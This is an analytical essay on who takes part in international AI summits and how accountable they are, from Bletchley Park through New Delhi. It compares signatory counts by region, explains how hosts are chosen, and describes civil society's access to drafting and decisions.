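# Inclusiveness and Accountability in International AI Safety Forums

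## The forums and how to judge them

International AI safety forums are meetings at which governments discuss the risks of artificial intelligence and what to do about them, usually with some AI companies, researchers and other organisations attending. The best known are the AI summits, which the United Kingdom started at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three, and Switzerland will host the fifth in June 2027. The first summit dealt with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time. Later hosts added jobs, energy, economic growth and access to the technology. Since July 2026 the United Nations has also run an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state.

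Critics of these meetings complain that too few of the people AI affects get a say, and that nobody makes governments and companies keep their public promises. A remedy for one problem can make the other worse.

### The forums side by side

| Forum | Date | Host | Stated theme | Main text | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park (AI Safety Summit) | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Safety of frontier AI | Bletchley Declaration | Political declaration, no legal duty |
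| Seoul (AI Seoul Summit) | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement | Political declarations, no legal duty |
| Paris (AI Action Summit) | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Public interest AI, future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, global AI governance | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | Political declaration, no legal duty |
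| New Delhi (AI Impact Summit) | 18–19 February 2026, within a longer week of events | India | Sharing AI's benefits, under seven "chakras" or pillars | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | Political declaration, no legal duty |
| Geneva (Geneva AI Summit) | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | None yet | None yet |
| UN Global Dialogue | Yearly, first in July 2026 in Geneva | United Nations | AI governance, with all member states | General Assembly resolution 79/325, which set it up | Resolution, not a treaty |

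Governments that endorse a summit declaration are not legally bound to follow it. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the Indian text nonbinding, and officials in Brussels classified the Paris statement as a non-binding instrument ("NBI"). The wording of the declarations is also weak. In the UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories "resolve" to cooperate on frontier risks. In a late draft of the Indian text, which the Council of the European Union circulated as *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), the signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" platforms and guidelines, nearly all of which the draft describes as voluntary.

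A General Assembly resolution established the UN Global Dialogue as a standing yearly meeting. The summits have no such mandate, though neither the resolution nor the summits can compel states to do anything about AI.

Older groups of states also work on AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has maintained AI principles since 2019 and runs an observatory of national AI policies. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima Process in 2023. The G20, which adds China, India, Brazil and other large economies, agreed on AI principles that draw on the OECD's. None of the three concentrates on the most capable systems. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo written shortly before the Paris summit, gives that gap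 as the reason for having separate summits.

### How a summit runs

A summit needs a government that wants to hold it. In 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, proposed a global AI summit in London by the end of 2019, but nobody held it. In 2023 three companies whose products such a summit would discuss pressed for one. The chief executives of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that May and argued that Britain could lead it, and he announced a summit in June (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*).

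The host then draws up the guest list and the agenda, and nobody else has a formal say in either. Sunak's team invited China over the objections of hawks in his own party because it thought an agreement without Chinese support would mean far less. The team published five objectives on 4 September, eight weeks before the summit, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Hosts usually consult experts but make the final decisions themselves, and Velasco and colleagues observed that each summit's focus had largely followed the host's national priorities.

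Officials mostly finish a summit's declaration before ministers meet. This process is unusually well documented for Paris, because the EU's member states had to approve the text before the European Commission could endorse it on the Union's behalf. The Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opened the vote on 5 February, five days before the summit, and gave governments until noon the next day to respond. The Council extended the vote twice, and every delegation had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) includes a note from Italy saying that too few details were available about one of the initiatives, so it would decide later whether to join.

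The draft that circulated on 7 February, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), described the summit in the past tense before it had taken place. It reported a discussion of AI and energy there among participants from "XX countries". The final version, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, replaced "XX" with "over 100".

Talks over a declaration sometimes run late. Fortune reported that observers expected the New Delhi declaration on a Friday and got it late on Saturday. Its opening sentences still match the draft from eleven days earlier almost word for word, according to the Embassy of India in Belgrade's copy of *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). Governments can also sign after a summit. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, nearly a year after the summit, where the official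 list does not show it as present. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) lists three more countries that signed the New Delhi text within days of its release.

Companies make their promises in separate documents and do not sign the declarations. At Bletchley, the leaders of ten countries and the EU met the heads of firms such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral. The meeting produced a plan for governments to test new models before release, which the UK published as *Safety Testing* (2023). At Seoul, sixteen developers made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In the Australian government's copy of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders merely "note" these commitments.

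The AI summits have no treaty or permanent office behind them. In climate diplomacy, states first agreed a treaty, which created the secretariat that now organises the yearly conferences. The AI summits, as Velasco and colleagues point out, started with the meetings instead. A secretariat could keep records and track promises from one summit to the next.

The same memo makes a reasonable case for having managed without one. Leaders put their prestige behind an event they can shape, and other leaders then attend. A regular date also works as a deadline. In Seoul, for example, governments got companies to promise risk management frameworks in time for Paris. But a deadline doesn't make anyone responsible for checking whether promises were kept, and each new host currently decides how much of its predecessor's work to follow up.

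### Four levels of inclusiveness

In debates about who takes part in these forums, the Global South means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Some writers prefer "Global Majority" and include a slightly different set of countries. Civil society means organisations that are neither governments nor companies, such as rights groups, trade unions and community organisations. A process is multistakeholder when companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments.

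"Multistakeholder" is a broad term, and a process can fit it while giving only governments something to do. Velasco and colleagues argue that steering committees that mix states with outsiders, a model the Global Partnership on AI once used, achieve little if the outsiders are tokens.

A guest list is therefore a poor measure of inclusiveness. The memo speaks instead of a country's "level of involvement", which runs from watching, through joining the discussion, to negotiating and endorsing the final text. Four levels cover that range, and they suit a trade union or a company as well as a state:

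1. **Attending**: being present, in the room or online.
2. **Speaking**: having a place in the discussion while the people who will decide are listening.
3. **Drafting**: proposing or changing words in the text while it is still open.
4. **Deciding**: settling the final text, the agenda or the guest list, so that a refusal changes the result.

Signing a finished declaration is hard to place among these levels, because a state that can only accept or reject the text decides very little. New Zealand endorsed the Bletchley Declaration although, according to the official list, it had not reached even the first level. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) promises consultations before the summit that will be open to businesses, researchers and civil society. Participants will have a chance to speak, but whether they can help with drafting depends on whether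 Switzerland shows them a text.

New Delhi shows how far apart the lower and upper levels can be. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, put its recorded attendance at 600,000, compared with about 100 at Bletchley (the British chair's own figure is about 150). New Delhi was the first summit that people could attend without an invitation, so the two headcounts measure rather different things. Yet Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, complained on a panel there that civil society organisations had no part in the main discussions on the day the big technology chief executives appeared. Her panel was held in a distant room in the last slot of the last day.

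Alanoca and Okolo are critics writing a commentary, and much of their account rests on what Nelson and her fellow panellists said. Even if we discount their account heavily, the figure of 600,000 still applies only to the first level.

### Four parts of accountability

Officials use the word "accountability" loosely. The Bletchley Declaration, for example, encourages AI developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability", but it would be hard to tell whether a developer had done so.

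Political scientists define accountability more narrowly. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, described it as a relation between an actor and a forum. Here "forum" means whoever the actor must answer to, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor, and not a conference. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Judgement requires standards, which Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane included in their definition in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005). They wrote that some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards and to impose sanctions on those who fall short.

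Together these give a four-part test. There must be a standard specific enough that two honest people looking at the same conduct would agree on whether it complied. Someone other than the actor must check. The actor must have a duty to answer in public for what the checker finds. Failure must carry a consequence.

Suppose that a company announces at a summit, "We will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and publish the score 30 days before release." The pledge sets a specific standard but lacks the other three parts of accountability. Outsiders might notice a late score, but nobody is assigned to check the company's work or has access to the test itself, so a weak test would go unnoticed. If the company quietly skips a model, no one is entitled to an explanation, and the company faces no consequences.

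The repairs are easier to describe than to negotiate. A government's AI safety institute (a public body that tests advanced models) could rerun the test. The company could pledge to reply to the findings in writing, and the institute could pledge to publish the reply. A company that broke its pledge could be removed from the list of signatories. That penalty is deliberately mild. Bovens counted informal consequences such as bad publicity, so a voluntary scheme can meet his test of accountability without legal backing. But the company must be able to foresee the consequence. The mere chance that a journalist will write a critical article probably shouldn't count, because it applies to every promise.

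At Bletchley, Washington and Beijing signed the same text about frontier risk, which was worth having even though nobody could enforce it. Ritchie and colleagues call the declaration a landmark. A diplomat might object that this is the wrong test for a declaration, and for a first meeting that seems right. But later summits can be held to the test because it roughly matches what participants at Bletchley said they would want. The chair's summary records that several of them thought voluntary commitments would need "a legal or regulatory footing in due course", and that they agreed on the need for common safety standards that scientists could measure.

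### Why the two can pull apart

A forum can include many governments without binding them to anything. The United States, China and more than eighty other governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), it contained no concrete commitments.

The Bletchley testing plan was far more specific than the declaration of the day before, since it provided for governments to carry out testing before release. But it included no countries from the Global South, even though Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all attended the summit and joined the declaration. The plan came closer to accountability than the declaration did, but fell short because it was voluntary and the companies' part was to support "appropriate" independent testing, which left the standard vague.

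A plausible explanation is that when every state has to agree, any one of them can strike out a demanding sentence. A small group has fewer vetoes, and it can act on what it agrees if its members are home to the leading developers. Velasco and colleagues describe a similar choice, in which a summit open to all countries gains legitimacy but risks a watered-down result, while one limited to a select group reaches decisions that others will resent as the work of a rich club.

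A forum does not always have to trade inclusiveness for accountability. The Seoul Declaration has only eleven endorsers, but it is no more binding than the New Delhi text, which has many more. A large group can also hold its members to account. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, began with a couple of dozen signatories and now binds every UN member state. Its parties report their figures each year, and a committee reviews the cases of those that miss their targets.

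## Which countries are invited, sign and host

### How Britain chose its guests

The British government chose the countries that came to Bletchley and gave different reasons for its choice. In its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), officials said they wanted "a small number of countries" and other participants "who have already done thinking in this area". In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak described the guests as the countries "most advanced in using" AI.

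Neither reason explains why Kenya and Rwanda came while Sweden and Austria did not. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers a better explanation, describing the guests as a broad group of countries "from each region and income group". Britain seems to have wanted both the leading AI powers and a spread of other countries. China was one of the leading powers, and Sunak stood by its invitation even after his predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to urge him to reconsider (Chatham House, 2023).

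The organisers also limited the summit to around 100 participants to keep the discussion focused. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) attributes the limit partly to the size of the historic building. When a member of parliament asked whether the Chinese genomics company BGI had been invited, the government replied that it had "actively considered national security" in choosing partners and invitees (UK Parliament, 2023).

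Outsiders can't fully check how Britain applied these criteria because it never published the list of invitations. Asked in Parliament for both the invitation and attendance lists, Bhatti (2023), in *AI Safety Summit*, pointed only to the attendance list. South Africa, for example, isn't on that list, but it's unclear whether it wasn't invited or declined.

The official lists of who came differ. The declaration lists 28 countries and the European Union as "countries represented". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees last updated the day before the summit, has 27 governments besides the British one. It includes New Zealand, which the declaration leaves out, and omits Chile, which signed. New Zealand therefore probably attended but signed a year late. If so, Sunak was slightly wrong when he said, in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the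 AI Safety Summit* (2023), that every nation represented there had signed.

Observers drew opposite conclusions from this guest list. Lehuedé, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, wrote as the summit opened that representation "was never a goal." He noted that twenty Latin American and Caribbean countries had just signed a regional agreement on AI, while Britain was bringing in only a few governments. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) calls the summit remarkable for including low- and middle-income countries.

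By CSIS's count, nine of the countries at the Bletchley summit belonged to none of the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. But only three African governments and two Latin American ones attended. British ministers said that the signatories represented a majority of the world's population and economy. That measure can make a short list look broad when it includes India and China, which together have more than a third of the world's people.

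### From 28 signatories to 90

The number of signatories has not grown steadily. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement the next day, one country fewer than at Bletchley. About sixty countries signed at Paris, and ninety at New Delhi.

Published totals of New Delhi signatories vary because signatures kept arriving and because some writers counted organisations as countries. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 86 countries and two international organisations at the close, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) reported these 88 endorsers as "88 countries". Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then signed, bringing the total to 91 endorsers.

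The latest list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Comparing it with the earlier list from the Embassy of India in Belgrade suggests that Colombia joined last. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) is therefore also correct in giving the figure as "more than 90 countries and international organisations".

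The lowest count of signatories for Paris is 58, while Research ICT Africa gives 61. Late signatures and differences in how sources count organisations probably explain these differing totals too.

The table below compares the original Bletchley signatories and the latest New Delhi list with the number of UN member states in each region. It uses the UN's statistical regions, which put Türkiye and Cyprus in Asia and Russia in Europe.

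| Region | UN members | Signed at Bletchley | Signed at New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 3 (6%) | 12 (22%) |
| Asia | 47 | 11 (23%) | 25 (53%) |
| Europe | 43 | 9 (21%) | 35 (81%) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 2 (6%) | 13 (39%) |
| Northern America | 2 | 2 (100%) | 2 (100%) |
| Oceania | 14 | 1 (7%) | 3 (21%) |
| **Total** | **193** | **28 (15%)** | **90 (47%)** |

Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, every region outside Northern America gained signatories, but Europe gained the most. European countries' share of signatories rose from 32% to 39%. The New Delhi summit was the first in the series hosted by a Global South country.

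The European Union accounts for most of this. Six of its members signed at Bletchley and all 27 signed at New Delhi. The Council of the European Union sent the revised Indian draft to its standing working party on telecommunications nine days before the declaration's date. An Estonian or Maltese official could read the text alongside officials from the 26 other members, so signing took little extra work. Most small countries outside the EU have no such arrangement for summit texts.

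A summit's location may also affect which countries sign. Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Myanmar, Nepal and Sri Lanka signed at New Delhi but not at Bletchley. Pakistan, India's rival, did not sign at New Delhi.

### Who gets to host

Because hosts choose the guests, the choice of host matters more than any single invitation. The summit series has no published rule for choosing hosts. In the chair's statement that closed the Bletchley summit, the UK government (2023) named South Korea and France as the next hosts. India co-chaired the Paris summit and then hosted the next one, so co-chairing may help a country become host, though one case is weak evidence.

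Four of the five hosts up to 2027 are wealthy countries. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, a survey of how poorer countries take part in AI rule-making, Okolo and Raji (2026) see a "glaring absence" of leadership from those countries in the first three summits. They welcome India's hosting as a sign of change.

Governments in Africa and Latin America have organised their own meetings. Chile hosted a regional ministerial summit on AI ethics in October 2023, days before Bletchley, and Uruguay hosted the second a year later. Rwanda and the World Economic Forum held a Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali in April 2025, with more than 2,000 delegates from almost 100 countries, about as many countries as attended the Paris summit two months earlier. The Kigali meeting has no formal link to the summit series, and its results did not bind the next summit's host.

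### Refusals

China signed the declaration at Bletchley. Six months later, it took part in the ministers' session at Seoul but did not endorse the ministers' statement, for reasons that remain unclear. The G7 countries, the EU, South Korea, Singapore and Australia had issued a separate leaders' declaration the day before, and China was not part of that smaller group.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit statement in Paris. They seem to have had nearly opposite objections. The British wanted a firmer text, at least on security. A government spokesperson said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned in his speech to the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

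All three governments signed at New Delhi. The wording is a likely reason, at least for the United States. The signatories promise to work together "while respecting national sovereignty", and their paragraph on security recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", so a government that dislikes international regulation has little reason to object. Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with the reason it gave for refusing to sign at Paris a year earlier, because the New Delhi text is no clearer about governance and hardly discusses national security. Perhaps Britain did not want to offend a second host in a row, or perhaps it also had unstated reasons for refusing at Paris.

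Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, 26 have also signed at New Delhi. Nigeria and Türkiye have not, which could reflect an objection, a missed deadline or an official who had more urgent work.

### Counting the countries left out

The best-known measure of exclusion comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. The body checked which states were party to each of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN: the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, ministerial statements by the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118 were party to none.

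The two numbers that people often quote together are not equally informative. One of the seven initiatives is a G7 statement, so at most seven countries could have been party to all of them, however open the other six were.

The 118 countries that had joined none of the seven initiatives make up about three in five UN members, and most are in the Global South. This count treats a seat on a drafting group as equal to a signature on a finished text. It also leaves out UN instruments such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which covers UNESCO's 194 member states. Some of the 118, including Bhutan, Ethiopia and Fiji, have since signed the New Delhi text, but 103 UN members, over half of the total, have not.

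Counting only the countries that signed at every summit also confuses refusal with exclusion. China did not sign one of the main summit texts, and the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign another. None of the three would be counted, though none was excluded. A fair measure would require data on which governments were invited and declined. Such data is scarce; the British government, for example, refused to publish its invitations.

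### Africa at New Delhi

In *India AI Impact Summit*, Lillian Nalwoga (2026) of CIPESA, a Ugandan organisation that works on digital policy in Africa, counted only 11 African countries among the endorsers at New Delhi and called the summit a missed opportunity for the continent.

The official list has 12 African countries: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, the Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, the Seychelles and Tanzania. The same 12 were on the embassy's earlier version, so a late signature probably doesn't explain why Nalwoga counts 11. She also compares her 11 with "92 countries that attended", but 92 is the number of endorsers, including two organisations. Research ICT Africa puts attendance at more than 100 countries.

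These slips barely affect her argument. The African Union has 55 members (one more than the UN counts in Africa), so 11 endorsements are 20% of the membership and 12 are 22%. Only three African governments, or 5%, signed at Bletchley. The number of African signatories quadrupled while the total roughly tripled, so Africa's share of all signatories rose from 11% to 13%. That was a small improvement for a summit that had promised to elevate the Global South. Nigeria, the continent's most populous country, signed at Bletchley but not at New Delhi.

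Nalwoga suggests two explanations: India consulted Africans too little, or the summit's agenda did not match African priorities.

The evidence on consultation is mixed. The wording was almost final by 10 February, so a government that first saw the text at the summit had no real chance to change it. It is not known when African governments received the text. Yet Nalwoga herself writes that Rwanda co-chaired the working group on human capital and that African countries took part in the preparations. A short deadline can't fully explain which countries signed either, because the list stayed open after the summit, and the four countries that joined late were all Asian or Latin American.

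A mismatch of priorities looks less likely, at least on the headline topics. The declaration covers affordable access to AI, skills, infrastructure and research capacity, and the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, as Okolo and Raji summarise it, has much the same aims. The strategy also includes concerns missing from the Indian text, such as electronic waste and the loss of indigenous knowledge, but governments rarely refuse to sign a harmless document because it omits something. Those that did not sign may simply have objected that the declaration offered them no money.

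African governments are willing to sign declarations on AI. Okolo and Raji report that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at Kigali in 2025. At least 37 countries therefore endorsed that text but not the Indian one. The proposed $60 billion fund that came with the Kigali declaration could explain the difference, as could the fact that Africans organised the meeting. The African Union's support may also have made signing as easy for its members as the Council makes it for European countries.

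Limited staff and money are another possible explanation, and the lists allow a rough test. Okolo and Raji name 13 African countries that had a national AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025. Six of those 13 signed at New Delhi (46%), compared with six of the other 42 African Union members (14%). The gap is even wider for senior attendance. Nalwoga names six African countries that sent a head of state or a minister, and all but Togo signed, compared with seven of the other 49. So governments that already had people working on AI, or that sent a senior representative, were much more likely to sign.

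The numbers are small, and governments that care about AI tend to write a strategy, send a minister and sign the text, so none of these necessarily causes the others. Still, the pattern fits differences in capacity and attention better than disagreement with the text. That explanation doesn't account for Nigeria and Ghana, which had strategies but didn't sign.

### Whether signing counts as taking part

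Okolo and Raji would object to measuring inclusion by signatures at all. They argue that inclusion should mean giving countries a significant role in starting these efforts, not inviting them to the sidelines of a meeting or asking them to "sign onto agreements after they have been drafted". On this view, involving one African government in the first draft would matter much more than adding a twelfth African signature at New Delhi.

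Okolo and Raji therefore propose leadership that rotates among countries, as it does in the G7 and G20, and regional working groups "with real decision-making power". They also want clear metrics of inclusion and a way for countries to complain when a process fails them. They urge poorer countries to train officials, fund policy research at local universities and pay for travel to meetings.

A low count of African countries may partly reflect sensible choices by their governments. A small ministry may have two or three people for all of digital policy and must choose where to use them. Drafting a national law or an African Union strategy may well be worth more to the country than spending weeks negotiating a text in which governments "take note" of voluntary platforms. If so, a government can sign the finished declaration with little effort to stay on good terms with the host, or ignore it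 and lose little.

The reply is partly fair, but it holds only if the ministry had a choice. A government has no choice if it isn't invited, or if it doesn't see the text until the wording is fixed. A ministry short of money isn't choosing freely either. Nalwoga lists limited money for attending global policy meetings among Africa's difficulties. Wealthier governments can send people to every forum.

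Rwanda shows that a small country can do a lot if it chooses to. It signed at Bletchley, co-chaired a working group for New Delhi and hosted the Kigali summit in between. Countries can also help draft an agreement without signing it. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay all helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, but none had signed it by July 2025. Counting only signatures would leave out these five, although they had more influence over the convention than most of the ninety countries at New Delhi had over that summit's text.

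## How civil society takes part in the summits

Rights groups, trade unions and research centres can attend summits, speak and try to change the wording of declarations, though they don't sign them. Many now attend and speak, but very few come close to influencing the wording.

### From the invitation to the text

To influence a summit text, an organisation first needs an invitation or a registration, and its staff need visas, flights and hotel rooms. If it wants to hold an event under the summit's name, it needs the host to accredit the event. Its speakers need a slot that decision-makers will attend. Even then, heads of government and company chiefs usually meet separately, and officials negotiate the declaration in private.

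The Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre at National Law University Delhi, worked on the New Delhi summit with the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a human rights alliance whose members include technology companies, campaigners and academics. According to GNI's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities*, the two spent almost a year, from March 2025, persuading Indian officials to include civil society. They held seven preparatory events in cities from Oslo to Buenos Aires, and the Indian government accredited four of them. They also contributed to two Expert Engagement Groups, which India had set up to advise on the summit's themes.

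CCG had some unusual advantages. The summit was in its home city, so its staff needed no visas or flights, and it already had a relationship with the government. Foreign groups had to find the money to come. CCG and GNI supported 52 civil society leaders, mostly from the Global South (GNI elsewhere gives the number as "close to 50" or "four dozen").

CCG and GNI also held an official satellite event on 17 February 2026 for more than 400 people from over 55 countries. GNI counted 46 participants from governments and 37 from industry, so the audience included some people with power over AI policy.

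Two days later, Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to an audience that included heads of state and senior executives. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers did not let civil society attend that day. Two of the four authors are directors at CCG and the other two lead GNI. They had worked with the organisers for a year and praise other parts of the summit, so their complaint is more credible than one from a group that opposed the event from the start.

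Company executives could be at the venue when heads of state arrived, but civil society leaders could not. Security is a plausible reason for restricting access at that point, though it doesn't explain this difference.

CCG had more success before the summit. GNI credits the pair with helping to shape the voluntary commitments on multilingual AI that companies announced there, though this is GNI's assessment of its own work and it's unclear which words changed. The governments' declaration was harder to influence. Hickok and colleagues write that the procedure for turning outside contributions into summit outcomes "remained undefined". Even a group with local contacts, accredited events and a role in two expert groups therefore had no set way to propose text for the declaration.

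### Bletchley: the open letter and the critics inside

Three British organisations coordinated an open letter to Rishi Sunak, released two days before the Bletchley summit. They were the Trades Union Congress, which represents 48 unions with 5.5 million members, and the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories complained that the organisers had marginalised "the communities and workers most affected by AI" and that civil society's involvement was "selective and limited". They also objected to the summit's focus on remote risks and asked for "a powerful say and equal seat at the table".

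The signatories included Amnesty International and union federations that represent tens of millions of workers. They are usually described as more than 100 organisations, but that figure may be slightly too high. The first line of the release *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) counts "organisations, experts and campaigners" together, while the text below it refers to more than 100 civil society organisations.

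It is fair to call Britain's guest list "selective". The TUC names the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, among the signatories, but AI Now was also on the official guest list. The UK government listed it under "academia and civil society", along with university centres, think tanks and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funding body. This heading makes the number of independent campaigners look larger than it was. Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, said it was "hugely disappointing" that unions and wider civil society did not have proper representation.

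Critics who were admitted to the summit used their access to raise concerns. On the first day, civil society participants from Britain and the United States signed a joint statement, which the Ada Lovelace Institute published as *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). They called on governments to prioritize regulation of well-established harms. AI Now's executive director, Amba Kak, also attended the second day, when government leaders met company executives. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), she told them that a handful of companies risked further entrenching their dominance over the economy and social institutions.

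Kak spoke directly to the people in charge on the most exclusive day of the summit, but her presence didn't give civil society a role in the agreement on safety testing. The UK government's statement from that day lists only governments and companies as the parties that reached an understanding.

Matt Clifford, who helped plan the summit, said the guest list was small because space and focus were limited. He expected ministers, company chiefs, academics and civil society representatives to split the places roughly between them, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). British officials had also promised "several opportunities" for others to contribute before the summit, and they later published a summary of that work.

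This is a reasonable defence of a small meeting, but it doesn't explain how officials chose among the groups, and a union federation would have needed only one seat. Contributing beforehand is also a poor substitute for attending if contributors can't see what officials did with their comments.

### Seoul and Paris

In *AI Seoul Summit programme*, the British government again described the guests from industry, academia and civil society as "select". The governments that signed the Seoul Declaration promised to include a wide range of stakeholders in discussions about AI. But Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that had attended Bletchley, said in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* that Bletchley's lack of unions and civil society had "not necessarily been remedied" at Seoul. He saw the same problem in the new AI safety institutes, where civil society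 had little contact with the leadership and little presence on boards.

Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, was more positive. She praised the summits as the only international forum where AI safety dominates the agenda, and one of the few where American and Chinese officials discuss it together. Her view is compatible with Davies's, because a meeting can bring rival governments together and still leave out the workers whose jobs are at stake.

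AI companies pay for much academic research and control the computing power it needs. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data argued that, as a result, many academic experts have been trained in a narrow set of ideas. If he is right, a summit host could invite many more academics and still hear few independent views. He wanted governments to pay for expertise that doesn't depend on the companies, and Bello largely agreed.

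France gave outsiders a formal place in the preparations for Paris through working groups and a steering committee that mixed governments with other participants. Hickok and colleagues judge that these had "variable impact" and add that access to the main summit was restricted. Their brief assessment doesn't show which groups changed anything. Any that did probably had to act early, since EU governments were already voting on the text days before the summit.

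Campaigners also drew on the French summit's theme of public interest AI. According to the AI Now Institute, many argued for action on competition as well, because a public interest AI sector would struggle in a market rigged in favour of the largest companies. But AI Now says the lasting news story was President Emmanuel Macron boasting about France's own AI champions.

### New Delhi: who ran the events and who came

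Gupta (2026), in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, counted 793 public events in the Indian summit's programme and found that government bodies helped organise about 40% of them. Multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35%. Sinha (2026), in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, attributes the analysis to the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group whose founding director is Apar Gupta.

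By these percentages, governments organised roughly 320 events and industry about 280. That leaves about 200 for everyone else, including international organisations, universities and civil society. A quarter of the programme is a small share for such a varied group, but these events still outnumber the guests at Bletchley.

The percentages have several weaknesses as a measure of who had a voice. Gupta published them the day before the summit opened, so they describe the planned events rather than what took place. He doesn't explain in detail how he classified the events, and his government category includes technical and academic institutions that he considers aligned with the state. The figures also classify sessions by organiser rather than by speaker, so a session run by an Indian state's IT department would count as government even if a farmers' union spoke on its panel.

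Gupta's other complaint, which doesn't depend on these figures, is about who got high-level meetings. The summit had a "CEO Roundtable" for company chiefs and a "Leaders' Plenary", but no meeting of similar standing for labour leaders and human rights defenders. He argues that this arrangement puts companies on a par with governments and lets them negotiate any future rules directly with states.

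India's organisers offered much wider access than earlier hosts had, and civil society organisations could do more than attend. IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, published an open call for non-profits and civil society organisations to apply to hold official pre-summit events. It said that hosting one would help them shape the summit's "deliberations and outcomes". India also published the results of its working groups and included civil society sessions in the main programme.

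Some participants valued the openness for its own sake. In *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* (Davison, 2026), Claire Melamed of the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN's work, said she kept meeting young Indians who were using AI for new businesses and social projects. Few of them would have been invited to the Bletchley summit.

The recorded attendance of 600,000 is hard to interpret. Davison reports that an estimated 50,000 people were at the main venue, many of them hoping to find a job or funding. Her figure may be a daily one, and the 600,000 may count people again each time they returned. Neither figure shows how many people took part in discussions about governing AI.

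The crowds also made it harder to take part. Long security queues and traffic jams made some speakers miss their own panels. In *The Talk* (2026), CUTS, an Indian consumer organisation, noted gaps in logistics and communication. Delegates told Davison that some of the best conversations had moved to private dinners in nearby hotels, which left less space for people from technology, development and civil society to mix. Gupta reports that Delhi hotel rooms reached $6,000 a night.

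The summit's dates kept other people away. According to Alanoca and Okolo, Alondra Nelson pointed out that it coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. This was an awkward choice for an event meant to give the Global South a voice, and a host could easily avoid it by checking for major holidays before setting the dates.

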